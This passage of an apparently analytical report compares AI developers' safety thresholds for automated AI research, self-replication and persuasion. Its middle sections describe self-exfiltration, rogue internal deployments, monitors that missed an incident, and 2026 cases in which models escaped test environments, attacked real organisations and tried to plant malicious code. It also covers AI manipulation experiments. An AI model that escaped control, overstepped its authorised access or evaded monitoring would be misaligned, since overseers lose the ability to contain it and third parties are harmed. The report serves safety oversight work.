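| Google, automation | Fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities | Roughly comparable total cost | RAND's fourth security level |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Be able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers, or dramatically speed up AI progress | Up to five times the cost, or double the rate of progress | A strong argument that users, insiders and the models themselves won't cause a catastrophe |

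Anthropic's entry under "main response" is a recommendation for the whole industry. The company's own plans include logging all critical AI development work and using AI to search the logs for problems.

OpenAI's High level is the least demanding in the table, and the company has already released a model that meets it. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) gives OpenAI credit for admitting this but doubts that the extra monitoring and alignment checks would be enough when they mattered most. OpenAI's system card calls GPT-6.2 Astra the first model at this level that it is deploying *externally*, which leaves open whether an internal model reached it earlier.

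OpenAI calls the first test for its Critical level a leading indicator and the second a lagging one. Its example of the second is an improvement like the one from its o1 model to o3, made in four weeks, which implies that the same improvement would take about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace. The faster pace must also last for several months, so OpenAI could build three more generations of models before the indicator is met. The leading indicator should give earlier warning, but *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI gives no criterion for "superhuman". Models already exceed people at many narrow research tasks, so the company could argue either that a given model meets the test or that it doesn't.

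Google's acceleration level is also a lagging test, since a model reaches it only after helping to speed up progress. Google gives no figure for "substantially". Its automation level requires a model to do the work of "any team", which could mean one team or every team. Google recommends weaker security for the acceleration level because it expects the speed-up to come from many models built into how a company works, so a thief who took only the weights would get less of the benefit.

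### Anthropic's successive wordings

In October 2024, Anthropic added an AI research threshold for models that could "significantly advance" AI development. In March 2025, it split this threshold into two levels. One was for fully automating entry-level research work, and the other was for dramatically accelerating the rate of effective scaling, a measure of progress that combines more computing power with better methods.

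The February 2026 policy dropped the entry-level test. Business Today's *AI that can replace entire research teams* (2026) describes one of the policy's benchmarks as compressing years of scientific progress into a fraction of the time. Anthropic revised the details in April and again on July 8. It says the threshold should capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI that speeds up research further, but admits that this "has proven difficult to operationalize". Thezvi finds the newest wording harder to understand but acceptable.

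The changes matter for models that can do some researchers' work but not all of it. A model able to do all entry-level research would have crossed one of the 2025 levels. Under the July wording it crosses the threshold only if progress also speeds up enough. (Whether a company should be free to redraw a threshold as its models approach it is a separate dispute.)

### Full substitution at up to five times the cost

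Under the first of Anthropic's two tests, a model crosses the threshold if it could fully replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five. Anthropic only has to conclude that the model could do this, without actually replacing anyone.

Suppose the research staff cost $1 billion a year. Models that could do all their work for $4 billion would meet the test, although no company would choose them on price alone. They might still be worth using because they could work around the clock and a developer could add more without recruiting anyone. Allowing for higher costs also gives some warning before the models become as cheap as the staff. If the cost of running the models halved every year, a fivefold difference would disappear in about two years and four months. Google's requirement of roughly comparable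 cost would leave less time to prepare.

The "entire" condition is much stricter than the cost condition. Models that could do everything except choose which problems to work on would fail it.

### Why double the rate means 81-fold

The second test is about the pace of progress. Anthropic must observe or expect AI capabilities to improve at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. That rate must also be twice the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation must plausibly have caused a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

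Anthropic explains "double the rate" with an example. Suppose that in a normal year, developers use three times as much computing power to train a model, and better methods make each unit of computing power three times as effective. The two gains multiply, so the new model is like one trained with nine times as much computing power by the old methods. This is a 9-fold *effective scale-up*. Progress at double the rate would fit two normal years into one, giving an effective scale-up of 9 × 9 = 81-fold rather than 18-fold. Monthly growth would rise from about 20% to about 44%.

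Doubling researchers' productivity would produce much less than an 81-fold gain in a year. In the example, half the normal progress comes from buying more computing power, and more productive researchers don't speed that up. If their methods improved twice as fast and spending grew as usual, the year's gain would be 3 × 9 = 27-fold, which is one and a half times the normal rate of progress. To reach 81-fold, methods would have to improve three times as fast, because 3 × 27 = 81.

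Doubling the speed at which methods improve would probably take more than twice the research work, because researchers also need computing power for their experiments. If, purely for illustration, we assume that this speed rises only with the square root of the research work done, twice the work makes methods improve 1.41 times as fast. The year's gain is then about 14-fold, and overall progress is only about 21% faster than normal. Tripling the speed would take nine times the work. Under this assumption, a company could get far more research done and still be well below Anthropic's threshold.

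OpenAI's lagging indicator is much higher still. If a normal year brings a 9-fold gain, progress at five times the normal rate would bring about a 59,000-fold gain in a year. This comparison is rough because the two companies use different baselines, but it suggests that a developer could go well past Anthropic's acceleration threshold without meeting OpenAI's lagging indicator for its Critical level.

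Attributing the doubling to AI may be harder than measuring it. Suppose a company makes 81-fold progress in a year because new investment raises its computing power 9-fold and AI helps its methods improve 9-fold. Investment and AI each account for half of the extra progress. Anthropic would have to decide whether half is "substantially attributable", and whether the trend would continue if the investment stopped.

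### When AI speeds up research but progress stays level

In the July revision, Anthropic also decided that the threshold would not be crossed if AI sped up research dramatically but overall progress stayed steady or even slowed because something else was holding it back.

Suppose a chip shortage stops a company's computing power from growing. Better methods would have brought a 3-fold gain in a year without AI, but AI makes methods improve twice as fast, so the gain is 9-fold. Progress is then double the expected rate but no faster than in earlier years. The company stays below Anthropic's threshold, which requires progress to be double both the expected rate and the fastest past rate.

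Anthropic argues that if other factors keep offsetting the acceleration from AI, the trend may well continue at its present pace. The historical rate is also more practical to use, because a company can look up how fast its models improved in the past but can only estimate how fast they would have improved without AI. If progress is no faster than before, dangers should arrive at about the speed safety teams are used to.

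But the offsetting factor might not last. If the chip shortage ended and computing power again tripled each year, the company's gain would rise from 9-fold to 27-fold without any improvement in its AI researchers. The automation that made this possible would have been in place for some time, and the company might not have built safeguards for it.

Level progress at one company could also hide a change in the balance of power. If the shortage affected everyone and only one developer had automated its research, its models would gain 9-fold in a year while its rivals' gained 3-fold. After two years it would have gained nine times as much as they had. A thief who stole its models and had plenty of chips could speed up too. And if AI is doing most of the research, people may understand less of how the next model was made, whatever the pace. The policy itself notes that at this threshold AI might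 carry out much of the research behind the company's own risk assessments, and might be able to manipulate the evidence. (Sabotage by models inside a company is a threat model of its own.)

Anthropic has good reason to exclude this case from a threshold meant for runaway self-improvement, but the case should still trigger some response. The policy says that earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding safeguards may be sensible. A developer could set one at the point where it estimates that AI has doubled the speed of its research, regardless of overall progress. Full substitution would cross the existing threshold at any pace.

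### What METR found missing in February

METR accepted Anthropic's February rating of "very low" for automated research, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in the report.

METR objected to the coarse choice of answers in Anthropic's survey of 16 employees, the size of the sample, and the way the company framed the questions. It added that its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. The sample size alone is a serious limit, because even if 16 randomly chosen employees all said that a model could not replace a junior researcher, as many as 17% of their colleagues might still think it could, at 95% confidence.

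METR's more basic objection is that AI can accelerate research without fully automating it. Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI cuts 80 of those days to eight, while people still have to do the other 20 days of work. The project now takes 28 days, making it about 3.6 times as fast, even though the model cannot replace the whole team. A survey about replacing researchers could miss this speedup entirely.

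The work left to people then becomes the bottleneck. According to Winsome Marketing's blog summary of a report by Anthropic, human code review became the new bottleneck at Anthropic as the volume of code grew. Anthropic responded with an automated reviewer that catches roughly a third of bugs before the code goes into use. If AI keeps taking over whichever step is slowest, research could speed up a great deal while some human work remains at every stage.

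Anthropic's second test covers this kind of acceleration, but only once the company observes or expects progress at double the normal rate. METR recommended larger surveys with finer-grained answers, and other evidence that would give earlier warning.

### What the newer evidence shows

In August Anthropic again concluded that its models had not crossed the threshold, though they had by then saturated its most concrete tests. In one exercise, Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and tells it to make the code run as fast as possible. Winsome Marketing reports that Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025 and Claude Mythos Preview 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. This is real AI research work, but it has a clear goal and a score, which researchers often lack.

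The August Risk Report also gives results from a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers. Thezvi reports scores of 54.8% for Mythos Preview, 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 62.8% for Model 2, the unreleased internal model. These scores don't mean that Model 2 can do 62.8% of the company's research. Mythos 5 scored below its predecessor, so a difference of a few points may mean little, but Model 2's 12.5-point lead over Mythos 5 is more likely to reflect a real difference.

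On the AECI, a broader index of capability, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead, which thezvi equates to about a month of progress. He suspects Anthropic didn't give the model many general skills because it wanted it for internal work. If so, Anthropic's second test, which uses a measure of aggregate capabilities, could understate progress in the abilities that matter most for automating research.

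The Next Web reports that Claude writes a large majority of the code that Anthropic merges into its production systems. Yet Anthropic believes that its research is less than twice as fast as it would be without AI, according to a news item on Webull, a trading platform. If that is right, the company is probably some way below its second test, because doubling the speed of research would not double the rate of progress. But nobody can observe this speedup directly, and METR's doubts about surveys are a reason not to rely heavily on the estimate.

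METR, an outside evaluator, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR found that time horizons on its largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, and in coding and optimisation they usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

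If the trend continued from 27 hours, models would reach tasks that take a person a working month (about 170 hours) in just under ten months, and a working year (2,000 hours) in just under two years. That would not show whether AI could replace a research staff, because a model with a 27-hour horizon fails half the tasks of that length, and much research has no answer that a tester can check. METR does find, though, that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score.

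The trend in time horizons is also weak evidence about acceleration. An increase from one hour to 27 hours over 20 months is about 4.75 doublings, or one every 4.2 months. A doubling time of 3.6 months is somewhat faster, but METR changed its tasks in between, which may explain the difference. A doubling time of 3.6 months would be twice the normal rate only if the normal doubling time were 7.2 months. Even then, time horizons could not show whether AI, more chips or more researchers had caused the change.

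These results make it hard to argue, as Anthropic did in February, that models are far from automating AI research. But they don't show that any company has reached full substitution or doubled its rate of progress through automation. OpenAI's High level fits the evidence better, because it describes a very useful assistant to researchers who still direct the work.

### Evidence that only the developer has

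When a company tests whether a model can help with weapons, it has to allow for outsiders who may put much more effort into bringing out that ability. But Google doesn't expect any other group to put significantly more effort than it does into automating AI research, so it uses its own progress at speeding up that research as evidence, in addition to tests.

An AI company can watch its own researchers use the model on the work that the threat model covers, whereas a biosecurity team has to infer from exercises what an attacker might do. The company can see how long projects take, how many experiments fail and which tasks people still do themselves. It can also notice a speed-up that comes from many models working together, which a test of one model could miss.

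The same fact makes outside checking harder. Researchers at a university can test a released model's knowledge of virology, but they can't see how quickly a company's methods are improving, how much computing power it uses or what its unreleased models do. Model 2 shows how incomplete the public record can be. The company that holds the evidence also has an incentive to conclude that its model hasn't crossed a threshold, since finding that it has could halt the company's work.

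The critique of OpenAI's threshold notes that self-improvement was the only tracked category with no outside evaluators in the GPT-5.5 system card. Biology and cybersecurity each had at least two. The critique argues that independent bodies, not the companies, should decide when a model has reached the threshold. EconoTimes reports that nonprofits in California have asked a court to bar AI systems from autonomously conducting or directing research into more capable ones. To enforce such an order, someone outside the companies would have to determine whether AI systems were doing this.

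Anthropic's rule for external review applies only after the company itself has found that a model crossed this threshold, so if it wrongly finds that none has, nobody else has to check. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could have asked for a review of the August report but did not, and thezvi thinks it should do so next time.

Closer access is possible. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes how one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic, with access to internal systems, to test the software that monitors Anthropic's AI agents. A similar arrangement could let a reviewer examine how the company's pace of research has changed and interview more of its staff. Confidentiality need not rule this out, since METR also saw unpublished material for its review of the February report.

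A reviewer would still need to know what rate of progress the company counted as normal before AI began to help. Anthropic's 9-fold figure is only an illustration, and a small change in the baseline moves the threshold a lot. If the company later decided that a normal year would have brought a 20-fold gain, double the rate would mean 400-fold instead of 81-fold. Developers should therefore record their baseline and how they calculated it now, and give both to an outside reviewer before anyone knows which figure would put a model over the threshold.

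## Whether self-replication needs its own threshold

AI research automation takes place on a developer's own computers, where staff can shut a model down, but a model capable of self-replication could copy itself to computers they don't control. In 2023 Anthropic treated this ability as a trigger for stronger safeguards. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all still consider the danger in some form, but none now has a capability threshold for self-replication.

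### From a trigger to one pathway among eight

Anthropic's first policy had a threshold for *autonomous replication and adaptation*, and a model that crossed it needed stricter safeguards. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced the threshold with a "checkpoint". Reaching the checkpoint would lead to more testing and faster work on stronger safeguards, but would not automatically require those safeguards. Anthropic said it had chosen the original threshold partly to have one in place while it learned more about the threats. It no longer believed that these abilities, at the levels it had first considered, called for the ASL-3 standard.

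The current policy has neither the trigger nor the checkpoint. Its misalignment threshold applies to models that an organisation relies on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and a "moderate capacity" for autonomous action and subterfuge. A model could cross this threshold without being able to copy itself.

Anthropic's risk reports still cover *self-exfiltration*, in which a model copies its own weights out of its developer's control. The pilot report (Anthropic, 2025) listed it sixth among the risk pathways, after leaks that sabotage the developer. By February 2026 Anthropic had removed leaks and settled on eight pathways. It kept those eight in August, when it rated the overall risk from misalignment "low". In these pathways, a model could do safety research badly across the board or sabotage it at chosen points. It could plant hidden flaws in code, or corrupt training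 data, to help later misaligned models. It could exfiltrate itself or keep running inside the company without permission. It could also sabotage research at other AI developers or undermine decisions in major governments.

A model running without permission inside the company already has computers and doesn't need money, so this pathway may be easier than escape. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the danger at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that their internal agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running autonomously without human knowledge. This finding supports Anthropic's shift of attention from copying to access and subterfuge.

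Google made a similar choice with its Tracked Capability Level for stealth and situational awareness. *Situational awareness* is a model's ability to discover and use relevant details of its setting, and *stealth* is its ability to get around basic oversight. Both would help a model escape, but they would also help it do harm without escaping. OpenAI lists replication separately, but only as a Research Category, so the ability doesn't trigger its own safeguards.

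### Copies that nobody can recall

The best argument for a separate threshold is that a developer can't undo a successful escape. If a model proves dangerous on the developer's own service, the developer can tighten the filters, close accounts or withdraw the model. None of this affects a copy running on someone else's computers. Suppose 50 copies are running and investigators have an independent 95% chance of finding each one. They have only about an 8% chance of finding them all, and any copy they miss could start replicating again. The developer therefore has to act before the first copy gets out.

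Anthropic recognises this difference in its August report by arguing separately about reversible and irreversible threats. The main irreversible threats are self-exfiltration and a persistent rogue deployment. The report's other six pathways can also lead to catastrophe, but staff may still be able to repair a corrupted dataset or a hidden flaw if they discover it in time.

Whether self-replication needs its own threshold depends partly on what the model copies. An agent could copy only the software around the model and keep sending requests to the developer's service. The developer could stop every such copy by refusing the requests, provided it could recognise them. The answer also depends on whether anyone can download the model's weights, because nobody can recall published weights, even if the model never copies itself. For such a model, a replication threshold would be useful only if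 the developer applied it before publishing the weights.

### Motive, money and computers

A model that can copy itself is dangerous only if it also has a reason to do so and can pay for computers to run on or take them from other people. Large models need expensive hardware, and its owners may notice when someone else is using it.

An escaped model keeps spreading if each copy makes, on average, more than one further copy before someone shuts it down. At a hypothetical average of 0.8, one escaped model leads to about five copies in total, including the first, and then the spread stops. At a hypothetical average of 1.2, the number keeps growing, and the twentieth round of copying alone produces about 38. Either a modest improvement in the model or a slower response by defenders could raise the average from 0.8 to 1.2. The danger therefore depends on conditions outside the model as well as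 on the model itself, which makes it hard to express as a capability threshold.

Critics of a separate threshold can also argue that a model would reach other thresholds first. To spread widely, it would have to either break into defended systems or earn money and get past identity checks, and it would have to avoid detection throughout. A model with those abilities would probably already have reached a cyber threshold or Google's level for stealth. Some of the safeguards would also be the same. Google notes that protecting the weights from thieves also protects against a model exfiltrating itself, though it concedes that RAND's security levels weren't specifically designed for this use.

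This argument works better for Google and OpenAI than for Anthropic, which has no cyber threshold. Anthropic has to rely on its misalignment threshold, which accounts for how much access a model has. The argument also assumes that self-replication is difficult, but tests show that the difficulty depends heavily on the conditions.

### Testing the parts and the whole

A threat model for self-replication has to cover at least four abilities. *RepliBench*, a set of tests that the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) introduced in 2025, divides the problem this way:

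- *Obtaining resources*: getting money and computing power.
- *Exfiltrating weights*: getting a copy of the model out of the place where its developer keeps it.
- *Replicating*: setting up a working copy on another computer.
- *Persisting*: keeping the copy running for a long time.

The institute built 86 tasks in 20 groups and tested five frontier models on them. It found that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication, but succeeded at many of its components and were improving quickly. They could rent computers from cloud providers and exfiltrate weights when the security was simple. They struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would keep running reliably.

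The newest results in UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 come from the third quarter of that year. The five best models did well at the early stages of replication and worse at the later ones. Several of the abilities were improving, but only in controlled and simplified settings. According to the trade association techUK, the institute thought the models were unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions. These results are now more than a year old, so they are weak evidence about what Astra or Mythos 5.2 can do.

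RepliBench tests the component tasks of self-replication separately. UK AISI argues that a model that can't do these tasks probably can't replicate by itself, and a developer can use that in a safety case. Passing every task is much weaker evidence that a model can replicate, because the model may still fail when it has to combine them.

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) has since tested replication from start to finish. Several models took over vulnerable test servers and set up complete working copies of themselves there. The copies then did the same to new targets. Performance improved rapidly from one generation of models to the next.

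This is important evidence that models can now carry out the whole copying sequence, which RepliBench couldn't show. But the servers were vulnerable, and a model can only copy weights it can reach. A company's best model would first have to get past the security around its own weights. Its copies would then have to survive people's attempts to remove them.

Much weaker models can replicate when the conditions are easy enough. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) tested models in an environment that resembled a company's working systems. In the Qwen2.5 family, the success rate rose from 0% at 7 billion parameters to 40% at 32 billion and 100% at 72 billion. But general capability didn't determine the risk, which was clearest among highly capable models from different developers. The paper proposed a separate early-warning threshold, set at 0.4 on its own scale, and recommended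 stronger safeguards and monitoring for any model near or above it.

These results help explain why Anthropic gave up its original trigger. If a threshold requires only copying under easy conditions, models that pose little danger will cross it. A threshold based on survival in the real world would describe the danger much better, but nobody could test for it directly without letting a self-replicating model loose.

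A workable threshold would have to lie between these two. A developer could ask whether a model can complete the whole sequence in a closed network that has ordinary security and people trying to remove the copies. Crossing the threshold could also require safeguards that cyber thresholds may not, such as a plan agreed with cloud providers for finding and shutting down copies. This would be useful even if a cyber threshold had already been crossed, because a filter that stops customers from getting help with attacks has no effect on a model running outside the system where the filter is installed.

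### Why propensity matters when the model is the actor

A model's *propensity* is its tendency to do something when it has the ability and the opportunity. Developers can largely ignore propensity when they assess the risk of people misusing a model for chemical weapons attacks or cyberattacks, because they can estimate the number of attempts from the number of people who already want to carry out such attacks. When the model itself is the actor, the number of attempts depends on how the model behaves, which depends partly on how the developer trained it.

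Two models with the same score on a test of ability can therefore pose very different risks. Suppose each would succeed in one out of 1,000 escape attempts, and each runs 100 million times a year. If the first model attempts to escape in one run out of 100 million, the expected number of escapes is 0.001 a year. If the second does so in one run out of 100,000, the expected number is one a year.

Google and Anthropic both consider evidence about a model's propensities when making decisions. Anthropic accepts it as one part of an argument about sabotage. Google can accept the risk from a model at its stealth level if it judges the model very unlikely to have the propensities needed to cause significant harm.

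But rare behaviour is hard to rule out. If testers see no escape attempts in 10,000 runs, the true rate could be as high as about three in 10,000, at 95% confidence. At that rate, 100 million runs would produce about 30,000 attempts. This estimate holds only if the tests resemble real use and the model behaves the same way in both. Anthropic warns in its policy that models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing.

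### Models that reached outside systems in 2026

Several incidents in 2026 gave developers evidence about propensity that their planned tests had not produced:

- OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on July 21. Several of its models had got out of an isolated test environment.
- Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, describes the three break-ins, at three different organisations, that Anthropic found when it searched its records. In September Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.
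- In August UK AISI disclosed unsanctioned actions during its own cyber tests, the most serious of which was an attempt to put malicious code into a real open-source project. Lagonsin (2026), in *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions*, reports 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs, across seven models.
- Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes milder cases on real websites, including some run by American government agencies. Anthropic found minimal real-world impact and considered these cases much less severe.

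IST, a security think tank, places three of the summer's incidents at Level 2 of its loss-of-control scale. IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) asks whether the leading companies' models have crossed a shared capability threshold. The incidents are evidence about how models use their abilities at least as much as about whether they have crossed such a threshold.

In Anthropic's four incidents, each run involved a single copy of a model working on the exercise it had been given. Anthropic found no goals beyond the task, no coordination between agents and no attempts to evade oversight. It did find *recklessness*, a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm, and *biased reasoning*, in which the model interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on.

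These findings are somewhat reassuring about the risk of a model that wants to escape for its own sake, but they weaken the argument that models lack a motive to replicate. A reckless model might copy itself because its task needed more computing power or more time. A threat model limited to models that want to survive would omit that case.

The models also behaved differently. Claude Mythos 5 carried on despite considerable evidence that the systems were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was allowed to attack it. When Anthropic reran parts of the exercise with clues that the attack was unauthorised, the model went ahead much less often. An internal research model stopped when it realised its surroundings were real, but that may have been luck, because it continued in most of the reruns.

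UK AISI's tests suggest the same thing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs. If those runs are among the 122 that Lagonsin describes, the other six models together did so in only one of the remaining 79. Some of that gap may come from differences in ability, since a weaker model may never get far enough in a run to have the chance.

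In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5. The newer models acted only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so it is hard to know what they would do on real systems.

The 80% figure also shows that an average can mislead. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler notes that the three incidents disclosed in July involved only six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic searched, or about one in 23,500. But most of those runs probably never put a model in a comparable position. A model can behave well in almost every run and still behave badly most of the time in a particular situation. Developers therefore need to test propensity in situations likely to lead a model to exceed its limits. Before these incidents, Anthropic had never tested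 models on a cyber exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality.

Cyber tests are an unusual setting, because the models had instructions to attack something and ran without the normal cyber safeguards. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. But its October cases, some of which came from internal use, suggest that a milder tendency to work around restrictions also appears outside deliberate hacking exercises.

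Anthropic had trouble interpreting the evidence even after the incidents. In July it attributed them mainly to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. In September it said it should not have drawn such strong conclusions about a model's beliefs from what the model wrote. One group of its newer monitors, which read a model's reasoning after a run, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led them to classify the run as causing no real harm. Its live blocking monitors caught such behaviour reliably in tests.

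Anthropic has agreed to give METR wide access to transcripts and staff for an independent investigation. Anthropic's checks before release had not detected misalignment this severe. The company believes the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. A developer that cites good behaviour as evidence against self-replication therefore still needs containment that works when the model behaves badly.

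## Whether persuasion belongs among the severe risks

OpenAI's first framework covered persuasion, but the company removed persuasion from its lists of risks in April 2025. Google has a threshold for *harmful manipulation*, and the EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to assess the same danger. Experiments leave little doubt that AI can change people's minds in conversation. The dispute is over whether this could cause harm on the scale these policies are meant to prevent, and whether testing a model before release would give any warning.

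### Why OpenAI dropped it and Google has a threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) treated persuasion as a danger because a model could produce persuasive content, up to its own level of skill, at almost no cost. Strong persuasion usually takes a lot of human effort, such as a one-to-one conversation or a polished podcast. OpenAI therefore defined four risk levels by what a model's content could achieve.

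| Level | Persuasive power of the model's content | What OpenAI expected to follow |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Similar to a low-quality article | Negligible impact |
| Medium | Similar to a typical op-ed, or a conversation with an ordinary person | Significant help for biased journalism, scams and election campaigns |
| High | Similar to a "country-wide change agent" | Possibly dramatic effects on elections |
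| Critical | Enough to make almost anyone act against their natural interest | A powerful weapon for controlling states and extracting secrets |

OpenAI's rules at the time barred it from releasing any model still rated High after safeguards. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, expected superhuman persuasion to arrive well before superhuman general intelligence, according to The Decoder's *How OpenAI aims to prevent catastrophic AI risks*. By April 2025, OpenAI's recent models had reached a Medium rating, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025).

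OpenAI now deals with persuasion through its Model Spec (its published rules for how models should behave), limits on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. It announced the change along with its five criteria for tracking a danger, but didn't say which of them persuasion failed. It was probably the requirement that a harm be immediate or irremediable, because people can change their minds again and opponents can respond. In its 2026 document for regulators, OpenAI prefers monitoring influence operations after release to testing for them beforehand. This is plausible, since a test can't show whether anyone will read what a propagandist publishes.

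Usage rules bind customers, but the company that runs a chatbot could also use it to persuade people. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments.

Google also thinks that manipulation would cause harm relatively slowly and that society could defend itself. It takes this as a reason not to require very costly security, but still gives manipulation a Critical Capability Level.

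Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind give further reasons for testing in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026). They define manipulation as influence that deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting biases or misrepresenting facts. They consider it harmful even when it fails, and note that small harms to individuals may add up to a large harm to society. The EU's AI Act puts more weight on outcomes, prohibiting subliminal techniques only when they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

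### The links that would have to hold

A threat model for mass persuasion needs four links:

- *An actor* who wants to change many people's beliefs and has a capable model.
- *An audience* that the actor can reach and whose attention the actor can hold.
- *An effect that lasts* until people vote or do something else that matters.
- *A severe harm* that follows from what they do.

Actors who would use AI for persuasion are easy to find. The influence operations that Anthropic described in September 2026 involved governments, state media, private firms selling influence to clients, and an opposition movement in exile. On present evidence, reaching an audience is the hardest step, because AI persuades best in long conversations that few people seek out. The step from changed beliefs to severe harm is the least studied.

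### How far a conversation moves people

The first measured effects were small. Messages written by GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, raised Americans' support for a smoking ban or tighter gun control by about 2–4%, according to *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (2024). *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that tailored or interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

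*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study, found that conversation does make AI more persuasive. Its three experiments covered 76,977 British adults, 19 AI models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted about nine minutes on average. The most persuasive standard model, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, moved opinions by 11.8 points relative to a control group. Conversations with two of OpenAI's models were 41% and 52% more persuasive than short written messages from the same models.

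Giving the model personal information about the participant added less than half a point on average. Telling it to rely on facts and evidence worked much better, raising the average effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points. The researchers estimated that a model optimised in every way they tested would move opinions by 15.9 points, but about 30% of its factual claims would be inaccurate. They also trained a reward model to pick the most promising of several possible replies. This raised the effect of a small downloadable model from about 6 to 9 points, making it at least as persuasive as an earlier version of GPT-4o. A propagandist could therefore avoid a large company's usage rules and still have a persuasive model.

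Akbulut and colleagues cite 2025 experiments by Lin and colleagues in the United States, Canada and Poland, in which AI persuaded voters by presenting relevant facts and evidence.

AI is also more persuasive than skilled people, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several kinds of human persuader in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. AI shifted political attitudes by 8.2 points more than randomly chosen laypeople did, 5.9 more than professional canvassers and 4.6 more than elite debaters, including four world champions. Its advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply. AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held AI to human speed and length, it only matched debaters who had received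 extra coaching.

AI's persuasive effects fade over time. In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the contest with human experts, AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. Someone trying to influence an election could hold the conversations shortly before the vote, so that less of the effect fades by then.

### From opinions to actions

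A person can change their opinion without acting on it, so Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Conversations with AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another (*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*).

The versions of AI that changed opinions most did not get the most petition signatures, and the correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type. AI changed opinions mainly among people who didn't already support the petition, but got extra signatures mainly from people who did. A developer that measures only opinions could therefore miss a model's ability to mobilise supporters.

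AI can also get people to give up small amounts of money. In the comparison with professional canvassers, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked with AI gave about 21p more than a control group, and those who had talked with a canvasser gave about 7p more. About four and a half months later, neither group was detectably more generous.

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured how Gemini 3 Pro affected people's opinions and behaviour. Their nine studies covered public policy, finance and health, and involved 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. About a third of participants read one-sided information cards. The others talked with the model, which had a hidden goal, such as getting them to favour a risky investment fund. For half of these conversations, the researchers also told the model to use manipulative tactics.

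In the policy conversations, the model used manipulative tactics in 30.3% of its replies with those instructions and 8.8% without them. Yet the two versions were about equally successful at changing policy beliefs, and both did better than the cards. Appeals to fear or guilt were even associated with less success. AI was most effective in finance and least effective in health, and results from India usually differed from those in the other two countries. A developer can't assume that a model that manipulates less often is less persuasive, or that a result from one setting applies to another.

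### What happens in ordinary use

In all these studies, researchers arranged the conversations, usually by paying people to take part. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) instead tested persuasion while people used a chatbot for their own purposes. The researchers built the chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters from three American states. After four weeks of normal use, they instructed it to argue against some users' views on universal basic income whenever there was a natural opening in a conversation.

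Eight weeks of this moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (a unit based on how much people's opinions vary). Support for a monthly payment of $1,500 moved by about one percentage point, too little to distinguish from no change. In another group, a single openly persuasive conversation moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations and support for the payment by 21 percentage points.

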